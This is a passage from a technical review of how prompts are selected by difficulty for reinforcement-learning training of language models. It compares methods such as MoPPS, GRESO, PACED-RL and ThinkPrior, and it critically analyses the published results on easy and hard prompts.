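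Kimi Team also says that reinforcement learning already has fairly good sampling properties because harder problems give larger gradients. This holds only for pass rates above 0.5, judging by the multiplier on the correctness update. Kimi k1.5 doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so its multiplier is again k(G−k)/G, which shrinks as the pass rate falls below 0.5.

The report is more careful than most about answers the model could guess. Kimi Team excludes multiple-choice, true/false and proof questions. For other questions, a model tries to guess the answer without reasoning, and the team removes the question if any of eight attempts is correct. A question that the model guesses correctly 25% of the time has a 90% chance of being removed, while one it guesses correctly 5% of the time has a 34% chance, so some guessable questions will remain. This check addresses the failure of every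 rule in the table above to separate guesses from solutions.

Other developers describe simpler rules. *DAPO*, *Olmo 3* and *MiMo* drop uniform groups and refill the batch, but do not apply a narrower pass-rate band in that step. According to Foster and colleagues, Meta's Llama 4 used a curriculum of increasingly difficult questions and filtered out those with zero advantage. These examples come from 2025 and are too few to establish what is standard now. They suggest that large systems have used both easy-to-hard schedules and the removal of uniform groups, while the best evidence for a narrow band comes from much smaller systems.

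### Tests of hard-first sampling and fixed schedules

In *Rethinking the Sampling Criteria in Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, Kong, Guo and colleagues tested Kimi k1.5's two sampling rules separately. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on the 7,500 training problems in MATH, using 1,024 prompts per step and eight rollouts per prompt. After 110 steps, the model trained with random sampling averaged 44.09% on six mathematics benchmarks. Sampling problems in proportion to 1−p, where p is the pass rate, raised that average by 0.57 points, and an easy-to-hard schedule raised it by 0.35.

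Gains that small could easily be luck. The test of the schedule was also limited, because training on problems at levels 4 and 5 started from a checkpoint halfway through the random run. The test compares a late shift to hard problems with no shift, so it doesn't show whether starting with only easy ones helps. Kong and colleagues attribute the weak result for 1−p to how many prompts with no correct rollouts the rule selects.

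Their own method tries to match prompt difficulty to the model's overall competence. Each prompt has a difficulty score D, and the model has a competence score C, which is minus the average of D over the dataset. A logistic function of C − D gives the expected pass rate on a prompt. D goes up when the model does worse than expected and down when it does better. D is averaged over all past visits to the prompt, so it is steadier than a single measured pass rate. The algorithm fills half the batch with prompts just above the model's competence and half with prompts just below it.

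Despite the emphasis on matching, the pass rate this rule targets depends on how much of the dataset the model can solve. Solving the equations that Kong and colleagues give for a stable state yields a target near 0.5 − C. When the model solves half of the dataset on average, C is zero and the target is 0.5. When it solves 80%, C is about 0.2 and the target falls to about 0.3. When it solves only 20%, the target rises to about 0.7. The rule therefore works somewhat like an easy-to-hard schedule, giving a weak model relatively easy prompts and a strong one relatively hard prompts.

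The method scored 45.89% after 110 steps, 1.8 points above random sampling, and reached 44.51% after 55. Its steps took about as long as ordinary ones, whereas dynamic sampling made training 2.33 times slower in the same set-up. The method is therefore a promising alternative to generating and discarding groups. However, the main comparison changes the difficulty estimates, the shifting target and the even split between harder and easier prompts all at once. The advantage could come from any of them, including the smoother estimates.

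*Prioritized Replay for RL Post-training* (2026) gives a reason to test such rules over longer training runs. Its sampler favors prompts with intermediate success rates, and for 250 steps it beat uniform sampling almost continuously on two benchmarks, with either one attempt or four per problem. The runs were then extended briefly but not finished, and performance fluctuated without improving much. The paper gives two possible causes: the sampler had left many problems in the dataset unused, and the learning rate may have been too high.

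## Measuring and predicting a prompt's pass rate

A selection rule relies on a prompt's measured pass rate, and with eight rollouts that estimate is often on the wrong side of one of the rule's limits. More rollouts would improve the estimate but require more compute. Since mid-2025, researchers have proposed predicting pass rates from earlier results, related prompts or a model that needs less compute, so that the system generates full groups of rollouts only for prompts likely to be selected.

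### Misclassification near the limits

For example, with eight rollouts per prompt, a band from 0.25 to 0.75 admits prompts with two to six correct rollouts. The number correct follows a binomial distribution, so a prompt with a true pass rate of 0.9 gets seven or eight correct 81% of the time. The other 19% of the time, the band admits it even though its true pass rate is well above the upper limit. A prompt with a true pass rate of 0.5, in the middle of the band, gets zero, one, seven or eight correct 7% of the time and is rejected.

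The same calculation for other pass rates, and for 32 rollouts instead of eight, gives these error rates:

| True pass rate | Right decision | Wrong with 8 rollouts | Wrong with 32 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | admit | 7% | 0.2% |
| 0.7 | admit | 26% | 21% |
| 0.8 | reject | 50% | 30% |
| 0.9 | reject | 19% | 1% |

Increasing the number of rollouts from eight to 32 nearly eliminates the errors at pass rates of 0.5 and 0.9 but makes little difference at 0.7. The standard error of a measured pass rate is √(p(1−p)/n), which at p = 0.75 is 0.15 with eight rollouts and 0.08 with 32. A prompt whose true pass rate is within one standard error of the limit can easily be measured on the wrong side of it. These errors also do the least harm, because a prompt at 0.8 is almost as useful as one at 0.7.

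When most of the pool is easy, the band can wrongly admit many prompts even if their true pass rates are further from its limit. Suppose 80% of prompts have p = 0.9 and 20% have p = 0.5. The band admits only 19% of the easy prompts, but they make up 45% of the admitted prompts because the pool has so many of them.

The harm depends on whether the system trains on the same rollouts it used for the measurement. An online band trains on them, so if it admits an easy prompt with six correct rollouts out of eight, the group is mixed and produces an update. A method that selects from past results has to generate a new group of eight, and for a prompt with p = 0.9 that group is uniform 43% of the time.

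### Estimates that go out of date

Pooling old rollouts with new ones makes an estimate less noisy but slower to reflect changes in the model. If a prompt's pass rate was 0.3 on one visit and is 0.7 on the next, averaging the two groups gives about 0.5, which is 0.2 too low.

Liu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient RLVR Scheduling via Graph-Structured Online Difficulty Estimation*, compared several estimators along the same GRPO run. The run covered three epochs of 150,000 mathematics problems with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. The errors are average distances from the success rate in eight fresh rollouts:

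| Source of the estimate | Early error | Middle error | Late error | Extra GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts once before training | 0.116 | 0.139 | 0.151 | 29.6 |
| Rollouts before every step | 0.063 | 0.054 | 0.049 | 45.3 |
| A learned predictor (PCL) | 0.404 | 0.336 | 0.328 | 7.4 |
| The prompt's own history (MoPPS) | 0.373 | 0.149 | 0.118 | not given |
| History shared among related prompts | 0.290 | 0.133 | 0.123 | 0.12 |

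The one-off measurement becomes less accurate as the model changes, but in this run a lack of history caused much larger errors than staleness. MoPPS starts by assuming a pass rate of 0.5 for every untried prompt, which causes its early error of 0.373. By the end, it is more accurate than the measurement from before training. All of these errors include noise from the reference rollouts, so even a perfect estimate would show an average error of 0.137 on prompts with p = 0.5.

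### GRESO and the record of uniform groups

The simplest predictor only guesses whether a prompt's next group will be uniform. *Act Only When It Pays* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) introduced GRESO, which bases this guess on the rewards from the prompt's earlier groups. In a GRPO run with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, they found that over 90% of the prompts with uniform groups in a given epoch had already had one earlier. The share of mixed groups fell to around 20% late in training, so dynamic sampling would have needed about five rollouts for each one it kept.

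But about 20% of the prompts that had produced a uniform group later produced a mixed one. The model may not have changed, since a prompt with a constant pass rate of 0.97 produces a mixed group of eight 22% of the time.

Before generating anything, GRESO skips a prompt with probability

1 − pₑᶻ

where pₑ is a base probability of exploration and z reflects how persistently the prompt has produced uniform groups. With pₑ = 0.5 and z = 3, the prompt gets rollouts at one opportunity in eight. The new rewards then join its history.

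Zheng and colleagues found that GRESO made generation up to 2.4 times faster than dynamic sampling did, and the whole training run up to 2.0 times faster. They tested three models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, and accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks was about the same with both methods.

### MoPPS and each prompt's success count

*Can Prompt Difficulty be Online Predicted for Accelerating RL Finetuning* (Qu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents MoPPS (Model Predictive Prompt Selection), which estimates the pass rate itself. It models each prompt's pass rate with a Beta distribution, a standard way to describe uncertainty about a probability. The distribution has two parameters, α and β, which work like counts of successes and failures, and its mean is α/(α+β). Every prompt starts at Beta(1, 1), which treats all pass rates as equally likely.

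After a group with s successes in k rollouts, the update is

new α = λ × old α + (1−λ) × 1 + s

new β = λ × old β + (1−λ) × 1 + (k−s)

The factor λ, between 0 and 1, gradually discounts old results. Suppose the model solves the circle problem in one of eight rollouts on the first visit and five of eight on the second. The first visit gives Beta(2, 8), with a mean of 0.2. With λ = 0.5, the second gives Beta(6.5, 7.5), with a mean of 0.46. Without the discount, the mean would be 0.39, further below the latest measured pass rate of 0.625.

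To choose a batch, MoPPS draws one random value from each candidate prompt's distribution, takes the prompts whose values are closest to 0.5, and generates rollouts only for those. Drawing values at random, a technique called Thompson sampling, gives prompts with uncertain pass rates a chance of being chosen because their distributions are wide.

Qu and colleagues also prove a bound on the error of the estimate, assuming that the pass rate changes by at most δ per step. With a sampling tolerance η, they show that with high probability

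new error < λ × (old error + δ) + (1−λ)/2 + η

The theorem gives practically no assurance. When applied repeatedly, its error bound approaches 1/2 + (λδ + η)/(1−λ), which is always more than 1/2, whereas guessing a pass rate of 0.5 for every prompt is never off by more than 1/2.

The experiments are better evidence. The rank correlation between predicted and measured pass rates rose above 0.5 and stayed there, but it covers only prompts in the training batches, so it doesn't measure errors on the prompts MoPPS left out. A variant that measured every prompt's pass rate beforehand and never updated the estimates did reasonably well early on, then lost accuracy.

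Two later papers tested MoPPS as a baseline for their own methods. They are Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Normalization*, and Sha, Zhai and Zhao (2026), in *ThinkPrior*. The scores below are averages over five mathematics benchmarks, except in the last row, which gives accuracy on MATH500 alone:

| Test | Random selection | MoPPS | Dynamic sampling | Rollouts for dynamic sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
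| Qu and colleagues, R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 48.6 | 51.8 | 52.0 | 4.0× |
| Qu and colleagues, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 59.3 | 62.2 | 62.4 | 4.0× |
| Kim and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 29.1 | 30.4 | 31.2 | 2.0× |
| Kim and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 37.2 | 38.6 | 39.4 | 2.5× |
| Sha and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 54.5 | 56.1 | 60.5 | 2.2× |

MoPPS generates the same number of rollouts as random selection, so its saving over dynamic sampling depends only on how many rollouts dynamic sampling needs. Qu and colleagues report that MoPPS used as little as 25% of dynamic sampling's rollouts, and 40 to 50% in the other tests. The saving in time would be smaller than the saving in rollouts wherever dynamic sampling's extra rollouts run on hardware that would otherwise be idle.

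MoPPS beat random selection in all five comparisons but never quite matched dynamic sampling. Its largest lead over random selection comes from Qu and colleagues' own tests. In those tests, performance collapsed during training with random selection, so the lead may partly reflect an unstable baseline.

MoPPS may also have done better in its own paper because it had more history for each problem. Qu and colleagues generated 737,000 rollouts for the 1.5B model on the 7,500 training problems in MATH, or about 98 per problem. Kim and colleagues drew from about 40,000 problems and trained for 150 steps, with 128 prompts per step and eight rollouts per prompt, which averages fewer than four rollouts per problem. Many prompts never come up in such a run, so a method that learns about each prompt separately has little data to use.

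### Sharing evidence between prompts

A learned predictor avoids this difficulty because it can score an untried prompt. Prompt Curriculum Learning (PCL) trains a language model to do this, but its predictions were poor in the comparison by Liu and colleagues. On Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, its early error was larger than the error from always guessing 0.5. On Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, its early error was 0.204, about half that of the constant guess. But over the whole Llama run, its predicted batch averages correlated at −0.23 with the measured ones, even though the correlation was positive within each stage. The predictions probably did not rise as the model improved.

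Even when a predictor works, it may not add much to a simple success count. *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026) tests a similar rule, in which a learned critic scores 24 candidate prompts in one forward pass, without generating text. The eight prompts with predicted success closest to one-half then get rollouts. The rule improved accuracy on two of six models, Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, and both gains held up in repeated runs. Random selection from the same 24 candidates did no better than plain GRPO, so the gains came from the choice of prompts. On one of the two models, a simple estimate for each prompt gave most of the gain, and the critic mainly added an early lead.

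Liu and colleagues use a graph to share results among related problems. An embedding model turns each problem into a vector meant to capture its content and difficulty. The method links two problems if each is among the other's 80 nearest neighbors, then sorts the problems into 320 clusters. Each cluster begins as a *difficulty state* with its own Beta distribution, but problems can move between states during training.

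When new rollouts arrive, the method alternates between two updates:

- It revises each problem's probabilities of belonging to the different states, using its initial cluster, its neighbors' states and any new results for the problem itself.
- It adds the new successes and failures to each state's counts, in proportion to those probabilities.

The method predicts an untried problem's pass rate by averaging the states' success rates, weighted by these probabilities. For a problem with earlier rollouts, it averages that prediction with the problem's own past success rate.

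Liu and colleagues used this estimator in three existing selection methods and gave every run the same number of rollouts, about 1.5 million. With Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, replacing GRESO's predictor with this estimator raised average accuracy on four benchmarks from 28.7 to 30.0, and replacing PCL's raised it from 24.6 to 26.7. The comparison doesn't include plain GRPO or dynamic sampling.

The state counts never discount old results, so the estimates lag behind the model. Liu and colleagues argue that this matters little because selection depends mostly on how prompts rank against each other, but a rule that targets a pass rate of 0.5 also needs the estimates themselves to be accurate. If every estimate is 0.15 too low, the ranking is still correct, but the rule will select prompts with a true pass rate of 0.65.

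GPS, a successor to MoPPS from an overlapping team, chooses each batch by combining past results with predictions from a small model that generalizes across prompts. According to *Small Generalizable Prompt Predictive Models Can Steer Efficient RL Post-Training* (2026), GPS performed about as well as dynamic sampling while using 31 to 34% as many rollouts. As with MoPPS, this comparison is in rollouts, not time.

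### A pass rate from the partition function

Kim and colleagues' method, PACED-RL, estimates the pass rate from a quantity that the training algorithm already computes. It uses a *GFlowNet* objective, which trains the model to match a target distribution over answers instead of maximizing reward directly. The target multiplies each answer's probability under the model before the update by e^(r/β), where r is the answer's reward. Dividing these products by the *partition function*, Z, makes them sum to 1, and a small network learns log Z.

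The loss for one rollout is the square of

log Z + log(current probability / old probability) − r/β

If the model has barely changed since it generated the rollout, the middle term is close to zero. The log Z that minimizes the average squared loss is then the average of r/β, or p/β. Multiplying by β gives

p ≈ β log Z

The exact relation also subtracts β times the KL divergence of the current model from the old one. Kim and colleagues measured this correction, and its average stayed below 0.004 throughout training.

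The partition function Z would be a poor estimate of the pass rate. For a pass rate p, Z is 1 − p + p × e^(1/β), so at p = 0.5 and the paper's setting of β = 0.05, β log Z would be 0.97. The network's output is close to 0.5 only because the current model has hardly moved towards the target. The network is in effect a critic that learns each prompt's average reward, much like other learned predictors.

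PACED-RL predicts pass rates with a network that takes a fixed embedding of the prompt as input. At every step, it estimates the pass rate of every prompt in the dataset and trains on the prompts whose estimates are closest to 0.5. For the 7B model, the estimation takes 0.11 seconds of a 370-second step. PACED-RL also keeps a small buffer of correct rollouts from prompts whose pass rates the network predicted badly, and trains on those rollouts again.

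With the same number of rollouts as plain GRPO, PACED-RL averaged 32.1 on the 1.5B model and 40.1 on the 7B model. Dynamic sampling reached 31.2 and 39.4 with at least twice as many rollouts. Without the replay buffer, PACED-RL's score on the 1.5B model dropped to 30.2, slightly below MoPPS and one point below dynamic sampling, so the new way of estimating pass rates doesn't explain PACED-RL's lead.

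Kim and colleagues also measured time on programming tasks, where extra rollouts are especially slow because the verifier has to run code. PACED-RL took 49% as long as GRPO to reach GRPO's best score on one benchmark and 67% as long on another. These figures include the effects of replay and the different training objective.

### Priors from another model

Problems have no history at the start of training, so ThinkPrior first has a smaller model try each one. Sha and colleagues generate 16 answers per problem with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and convert the success rate into a Beta distribution with the weight of about four observations. They keep the weight low because the answers come from a different model. During training, each group of answers adds its successes and failures to the distribution's counts, and older results count as much as newer ones.

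ThinkPrior averages the probability of a mixed group over each prompt's Beta distribution and picks the prompts with the highest averages. With groups of eight, an untried prompt at Beta(1, 1) scores 0.78, while a prompt known to have p = 0.5 scores 0.99. ThinkPrior therefore favors prompts already known to be useful, while the random draws in MoPPS give unfamiliar prompts a better chance of being selected.

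Sha and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 60 steps on 250 problems. In the first ten steps, 14% of ThinkPrior's groups were uniform, compared with 38% for random selection, 41% for GRESO and 43% for MoPPS. The results for GRESO and MoPPS are unsurprising, because ten batches of eight prompts provide hardly any history. In a larger comparison with 16 runs per method, the prior cut early uniform groups by 55% relative to the same method started from Beta(1, 1). Accuracy on MATH500 rose by only 0.7 points, with a confidence interval from −2.2 to +3.5.

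Combining ThinkPrior with dynamic sampling reduced the number of rollouts by 10.6%, from 8,256 to 7,381, and average accuracy was 60.5% either way. These counts exclude the 4,000 answers from the smaller model. If compute per answer is proportional to model size, those answers took about as much compute as 1,700 answers from the 7B model. Each run saves 875 rollouts, so the prior would make up for that compute only after about two training runs on the same problems.

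*Smart Picks in the Dark* (2026) shows how to estimate a question's difficulty without a reference answer. The model answers each question once, and the method counts the points in the answer that much later tokens still attend to. These points often occur where the model abandons a line of reasoning, and answers with more of them are more often wrong. The method uses a small labeled sample to set the cut-offs for which questions to discard, which to label and which to train on without labels. A model trained with labels for 29.3% of the questions did better than one trained on a fully labeled set, and training was 2.75 times faster. Like any offline estimate, this one becomes outdated as the model improves.

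### Prompts wrongly judged hopeless

When a system selects prompts by predicted pass rate, it gets new results only for the prompts it selects. If a wrong prediction makes it skip a useful prompt, it generates no rollouts that could correct the prediction. Selecting a prompt that turns out not to be useful wastes one group of rollouts, but their results correct the estimate.

Suppose the model solves the circle problem one time in ten. There is a 43% chance that its first eight attempts all fail, in which case MoPPS assigns the problem Beta(1, 9). A random draw from that distribution falls between 0.4 and 0.6 only 1% of the time, compared with 20% for an untried prompt. The published algorithm updates only the prompts it selects, so even if the true pass rate later rises to 0.5, the estimate stays at Beta(1, 9) until a draw happens to be high enough for the prompt to be selected. Applying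 the discount to every prompt at regular intervals, whether or not it was selected, would gradually reduce the weight of old results.

GRESO always leaves a prompt some chance of another attempt, but with pₑ = 0.5 and z = 5 that chance is only one in 32. If the prompt gets one opportunity per epoch, it has a 73% chance of not being tried again in ten epochs. *Goldilocks RL* (2026) guards against this more directly by choosing a random candidate with a fixed probability ε and otherwise the one with the highest predicted value. If a quarter of random prompts give mixed groups, filling 10% of the batch with random prompts means that about 7.5% of the batch goes to uniform groups.

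Methods that share evidence across problems can correct some mistaken estimates without another attempt at the problem. In Liu and colleagues' estimator, a problem the model failed in all eight early rollouts can still get an estimated pass rate of 0.45 once the model solves 90% of similar problems. This helps only if the problems are similarly difficult for the model.

ThinkPrior's prior can exclude a good prompt before the model being trained has tried it. Sha and colleagues identified 76 problems as useful, with pass rates between roughly 0.18 and 0.82, but the smaller model solved 21 of them either every time or never. Those 21 start with a score of about 0.001, while a problem that the smaller model solved once in 16 attempts starts at 0.26 and would still score 0.008 after 30 groups with no correct rollout. Under the published rule, the other 55 useful problems should therefore fill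 every batch for at least 30 steps.

Yet Sha and colleagues report that training had reached 69 of the 76 by step 30, including at least 14 of the 21. The published algorithm can't produce that result, so their trainer probably had another rule, such as a limit on repeating problems. Without such a rule, ThinkPrior would have left out more than a quarter of the useful problems.

Exploration may lower accuracy less than it did in Kim and colleagues' experiment. They compared choosing the prompts with pass rates p closest to 0.5 with a softer rule that selects at random but favors prompts with high p(1−p). The strict rule scored 73.2 on MATH500 and the softer versions 71.4 to 72.2. But because p(1−p) never exceeds 0.25, the best prompt was only 1.3 to 1.9 times as likely to be selected as a useless one at the settings they tried. The softer rule was therefore close to random selection, yet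 it scored only one to two points lower than the strict rule.

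## Whether rarely solved prompts teach more

Researchers call three kinds of prompt "hard". The model never solves the first kind, so every rollout in a group gets the same correctness reward and that reward has no effect. RLVR can use these prompts only with a change to the prompt, the reward or the algorithm. The model rarely solves the second kind, perhaps in one rollout out of 20. Prompts of the third kind stall, meaning that the model solves them now and then throughout training but barely gets better at them. Researchers disagree about whether to train more or less on the second and third kinds.

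Rarely solved prompts leave a lot of room for improvement, and GRPO gives each rare success a large advantage. But at a pass rate of 0.05, about two-thirds of groups of eight contain no successes, so all their advantages are zero. A group with one success also gets a smaller multiplier than an evenly split group.

### Training on the hardest tenth

Pikus, Tiwari and Ye (2025), in *Hard Examples Are All You Need*, consider a developer who can afford reference answers for only 10% of a pool of prompts. To measure difficulty, they sampled answers from the model before training. They took five answers for each problem in GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and ten for each problem in Tracking Shuffled Objects, a puzzle in which the model follows a series of swaps among seven objects. They then chose the tenth of the prompts with the lowest measured pass rates, the tenth with the highest,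 a tenth near the median and a random tenth. GRPO ran for 1,000 steps on each subset, with the same group size throughout. The gains are in percentage points over the untrained model:

| Task and model | Easiest | Medium | Random | Hardest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Qwen3-4B | 3.5 | 26.7 | 29.5 | 34.2 |
| GSM8K, Qwen3-14B | 8.3 | 24.3 | 34.9 | 39.4 |
| GSM8K, Phi-4 (14B) | 14.9 | 28.5 | 36.2 | 37.3 |
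| GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B | 36.5 | 39.4 | 39.4 | 40.3 |
| Shuffled Objects, Qwen3-4B | 0.8 | −3.2 | −1.6 | 13.6 |
| Shuffled Objects, Qwen3-14B | 3.2 | 10.1 | 12.5 | 22.4 |
| Shuffled Objects, Phi-4 | 29.6 | 28.8 | 28.8 | 32.8 |

The abstract reports gains of up to 47% for the hardest examples and 3 to 15% for easy ones. The largest gain in these results is 40.3 points, and the gains for easy examples fall within the reported range in only four of the seven rows.

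Training on the hardest subset gave the best results in every comparison. But a developer without difficulty estimates would choose prompts at random, so the random subset is the relevant baseline, and on GSM8K the hardest tenth beat the random tenth by only 1 to 5 points. The lead was 4 to 15 points on Shuffled Objects, but that task has only 125 training problems, so each subset contained about 12. The results are much stronger evidence against training on the easiest prompts than for training on the hardest.

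Phi-4 gained 37 points on GSM8K, so it must have started at 63% or lower, which is surprisingly low for an instruction-tuned model with 14 billion parameters. Some of the early failures may have been due to answer format or length. If so, part of the "hard" subset would consist of problems the model could already solve, and training would have fixed how it presented its answers.

Pikus and colleagues attribute the advantage of hard prompts to mixed groups. For the Qwen3 models and Phi-4, the hardest subsets gave mixed groups on 13.5 to 40.2% of training steps, compared with 2.3 to 14.2% for the easiest. Across all the runs, this share accounts for about two-thirds of the variance in the gains. It doesn't account for all of it, because on GSM8K these three models got slightly fewer mixed groups from the random subsets than from the medium ones, yet gained 3 to 11 points more. Variety may also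 matter, since a random subset includes prompts of every difficulty.

In a second experiment, Pikus and colleagues trained on every prompt with a measured pass rate below 25%. On GSM8K, Phi-4, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B reached accuracies of 92%, 84% and 86%, compared with 85%, 77% and 85% when trained on the full set. They also gave Qwen3-4B eight attempts at each of 15 problems from the AIME 2025 competition. The model trained on the hardest GSM8K problems solved six and the untrained model solved five, so the claim that hard prompts generalize better to competition problems is based on a difference of one problem.

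### Medium prompts against hard ones

*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* reaches nearly the opposite conclusion from the 7,500 training problems in MATH, a set of competition-style questions. The base model attempts each problem eight times. A problem is easy if all eight attempts succeed and hard if none does. GRPO then trains the model on one subset at a time, again with eight rollouts per group. These are average accuracies on five mathematics benchmarks:

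| Model | Untrained | Full set | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 30.91 | 37.63 | 33.57 | 38.08 | 31.88 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 36.13 | 46.68 | 42.99 | 47.64 | 35.45 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct | 21.30 | 20.81 | 20.80 | 21.29 | 19.74 |

Training only on hard problems produced scores 5.75, 11.24 and 1.07 points lower than training on the full set. Relative to the untrained models, the changes were +1.0, −0.7 and −1.6 points. The hard subset therefore mostly failed to help the two Qwen models, as one would expect if every attempt failed in most of its groups.

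The medium subset's lead over the full set is too small to trust. It is less than one point for every model, and one problem on the 30-problem AIME test changes the five-benchmark average by 0.67 points. The paper also gives a second set of full-data results for the 1.5B model, which average 36.67 instead of 37.63, a difference twice the medium subset's lead for that model. Training on any of the subsets failed to improve DeepSeek-Math, so its results are little help in judging which prompts are useful.

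The meaning of "medium" is also unclear. The main definition removes from the full set only the problems the model failed in all eight attempts, while an appendix also excludes those it solved in all eight.

A less prominent comparison in the same paper supports training on rarely solved prompts. It varies how many attempts the model gets at a problem when the paper determines whether it qualifies as medium. Increasing this from four attempts to eight raised the three models' average scores by 3.2, 2.9 and 1.6 points. Under the main definition, the change adds problems that the model failed four times and then solved at least once in the next four attempts. A problem with a pass rate of 0.1 has a 23% chance of being added and one with a pass rate of 0.5 has a 6% chance, so most of the added problems probably have low pass rates. For the 1.5B model, three AIME problems account for about 60%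 of the gain, so the size of that gain is uncertain.

### Single prompts that help or harm

The same study also trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on one problem at a time, using ten problems from each category. The published scores average 35.1 for the easy problems, 35.5 for the medium ones and 32.6 for the hard ones, compared with 31.1 for the untrained model. Training on a single easy problem thus raised the score by about four points on average, even though it can hardly have taught the model much new mathematics. Much of the gain on these benchmarks may come from general habits, such as finishing an answer properly, that almost any solvable prompt can reinforce.

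The results for the hard problems varied much more, from 26.0 to 39.8. The model never earned any reward on three of the ten. The problem with the best result started with a training reward of 0.43, so it wasn't really hard for the model and was probably labeled hard because of eight unlucky attempts.

A rare success can teach a model to skip its reasoning. On the most harmful problem, a geometry question, one rewarded rollout gave only the answer, 40. Training reinforced this way of answering. Over 58 steps, the average response on the test problems shrank from 511 tokens to 46, and accuracy on MATH500 fell from 65.0% to 48.4%.

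Wrong reference answers cause similar trouble. One problem asks how much Henry spent on nine pills a day for 14 days. Four of the pills cost $1.50 each and the other five cost $7 each, so he spent $41 a day, or $574 in total. The dataset lists 41 as the answer, so a rollout earns the reward only by misreading the question.

Selecting prompts with low pass rates raises the share that have wrong reference answers. Suppose 1% of the prompts in a dataset have wrong reference answers that the model almost never gives. Nearly all of them will be in the hardest tenth of the dataset, where they will make up about 10% of the prompts.

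*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* also looks for these effects inside the model with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into separate features. Training on hard problems produced 35 new reasoning-related features that did not appear with the other subsets, compared with five for easy problems and four for medium ones. It also weakened more existing ones than training on either of the other subsets. A feature counts as reasoning-related if it responds strongly to a list of words typical of reasoning, so the counts may reflect changes in wording as much as changes in how the model reasons.

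### How far the definitions explain the conflict

The two studies partly disagree because they define hard prompts differently. Pikus and colleagues ranked GSM8K problems using five attempts at each and took the hardest tenth, and those prompts later gave mixed groups on up to 40% of steps. The MATH experiments counted a prompt as hard only if the model failed all eight attempts. A model that solves a prompt 20% of the time has a 33% chance of failing it five times in a row, but only a 17% chance of failing it eight times in a row. The MATH subset therefore probably contains a larger share of prompts that the model cannot solve at all, especially since competition problems are harder.

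On this reading, the studies agree that prompts with occasional successes are useful and that prompts without them are not. But the different definitions of "hard" don't explain all the differences in results. The MATH experiments also tested a very loose definition, which counts a problem as hard if the model fails a single attempt, so half of all problems with p = 0.5 would qualify. The two Qwen models still scored 3.6 and 4.7 points lower when trained on this subset than on the full set, whereas on GSM8K, training on prompts with pass rates below 25% beat training on the full set. The choice of dataset and model must matter too, and possible formatting failures on GSM8K are one potential explanation.

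Neither study trained only on rarely solved prompts. That would require measuring pass rates with many more than eight attempts per prompt, then excluding prompts with no successes and those the model solves fairly often.

### One easy prompt and one hard prompt

Pang, Li and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Beyond Variance* that a hard prompt works best when paired with an easy one. Their hard prompt is an AIME 2025 problem that the model solves about one time in eight, and it solves their easy prompt about seven times in eight. GRPO gives the rare success on the hard prompt a large positive advantage and the rare failure on the easy prompt an equally large negative one. Each update therefore pushes the model strongly towards a correct answer and strongly away from an incorrect one.

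They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on this pair for up to 500 steps and compared it with a pair chosen because the model's accuracy on those two prompts had varied most during an earlier run. The scores below are pass@8, the probability that at least one of eight rollouts is correct. Pang and colleagues removed the training problem from the AIME test:

| Training prompts and algorithm | AIME 2025 | AMC23 | MATH500 |
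|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 21.5 | 75.0 | 82.6 |
| High-variance pair, GRPO | 16.8 | 77.9 | 88.4 |
| Easy-and-hard pair, GRPO | 16.3 | 80.6 | 86.5 |
| Easy-and-hard pair, weighted GRPO | 22.2 | 81.3 | 89.9 |
| 1,209 prompts, GRPO | 25.2 | 82.9 | 87.9 |

The headline comparison, 22.2 against 16.8 on AIME 2025, changes the algorithm as well as the prompts and leaves out the untrained model, which scored 21.5. With plain GRPO for both pairs, the easy-and-hard pair did slightly worse on AIME 2025, worse on MATH500 and better on AMC23. These results don't show a general advantage for pairing easy and hard prompts.

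The gain from weighted GRPO is also hard to explain. Weighted GRPO replaces the reward of 0 for an incorrect answer with a penalty of −λ, but dividing by the standard deviation cancels this change, as it does for the rewards of 1 and −1 in *DAPO*. Pang and colleagues derive this themselves, apart from the small stabilizing constant. Weighted and ordinary GRPO therefore have almost identical advantages and should give similar results, but their scores on AIME 2025 differ by 5.9 points. Unless the code differs from the formula, much of that gap is probably variation between runs. Variation that large would also be enough to produce the headline result.

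### Prompts that stall despite rewarded answers

Even if the model solves a hard prompt from time to time, training may not raise its pass rate. Chen, He and Zhao (2026), in *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models*, studied prompts that a model initially solved less than 10% of the time. They called a prompt unlearnable if at least one rollout earned a reward during training but the final model still solved it in less than 10% of 32 attempts. They trained each model three times with GRPO and dynamic sampling, and counted a prompt as stalled or improved only if all three runs agreed. In the table, the last column is what remains after subtracting the published shares:

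| Model | Stalled | Improved | No reward in at least one run | Runs disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 30.2% | 25.6% | 23.5% | 20.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 21.9% | 31.6% | 37.7% | 8.8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 16.7% | 14.2% | 47.2% | 21.9% |

The first two models were trained on subsets of MATH, and the third on about 40,000 mathematics problems. Among the prompts on which all three runs agreed, roughly half stalled.

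An obvious explanation is that these prompts have too few correct rollouts to learn from. Chen and colleagues tested this and several other explanations, mostly on the 0.5B model:

- **Replay.** They generated 32 rollouts per prompt and trained on one correct and seven incorrect ones, reusing an earlier correct rollout if necessary. Prompts that had improved before now improved more slowly, but the stalled ones still didn't catch up.
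- **Larger groups.** They trained on the stalled prompts alone with 64 rollouts per group, and the average reward hardly rose.
- **Looser clipping and no KL penalty.** Neither change helped. Clipping had affected stalled prompts no more than others, and their correct answers weren't unusually improbable under the original model.
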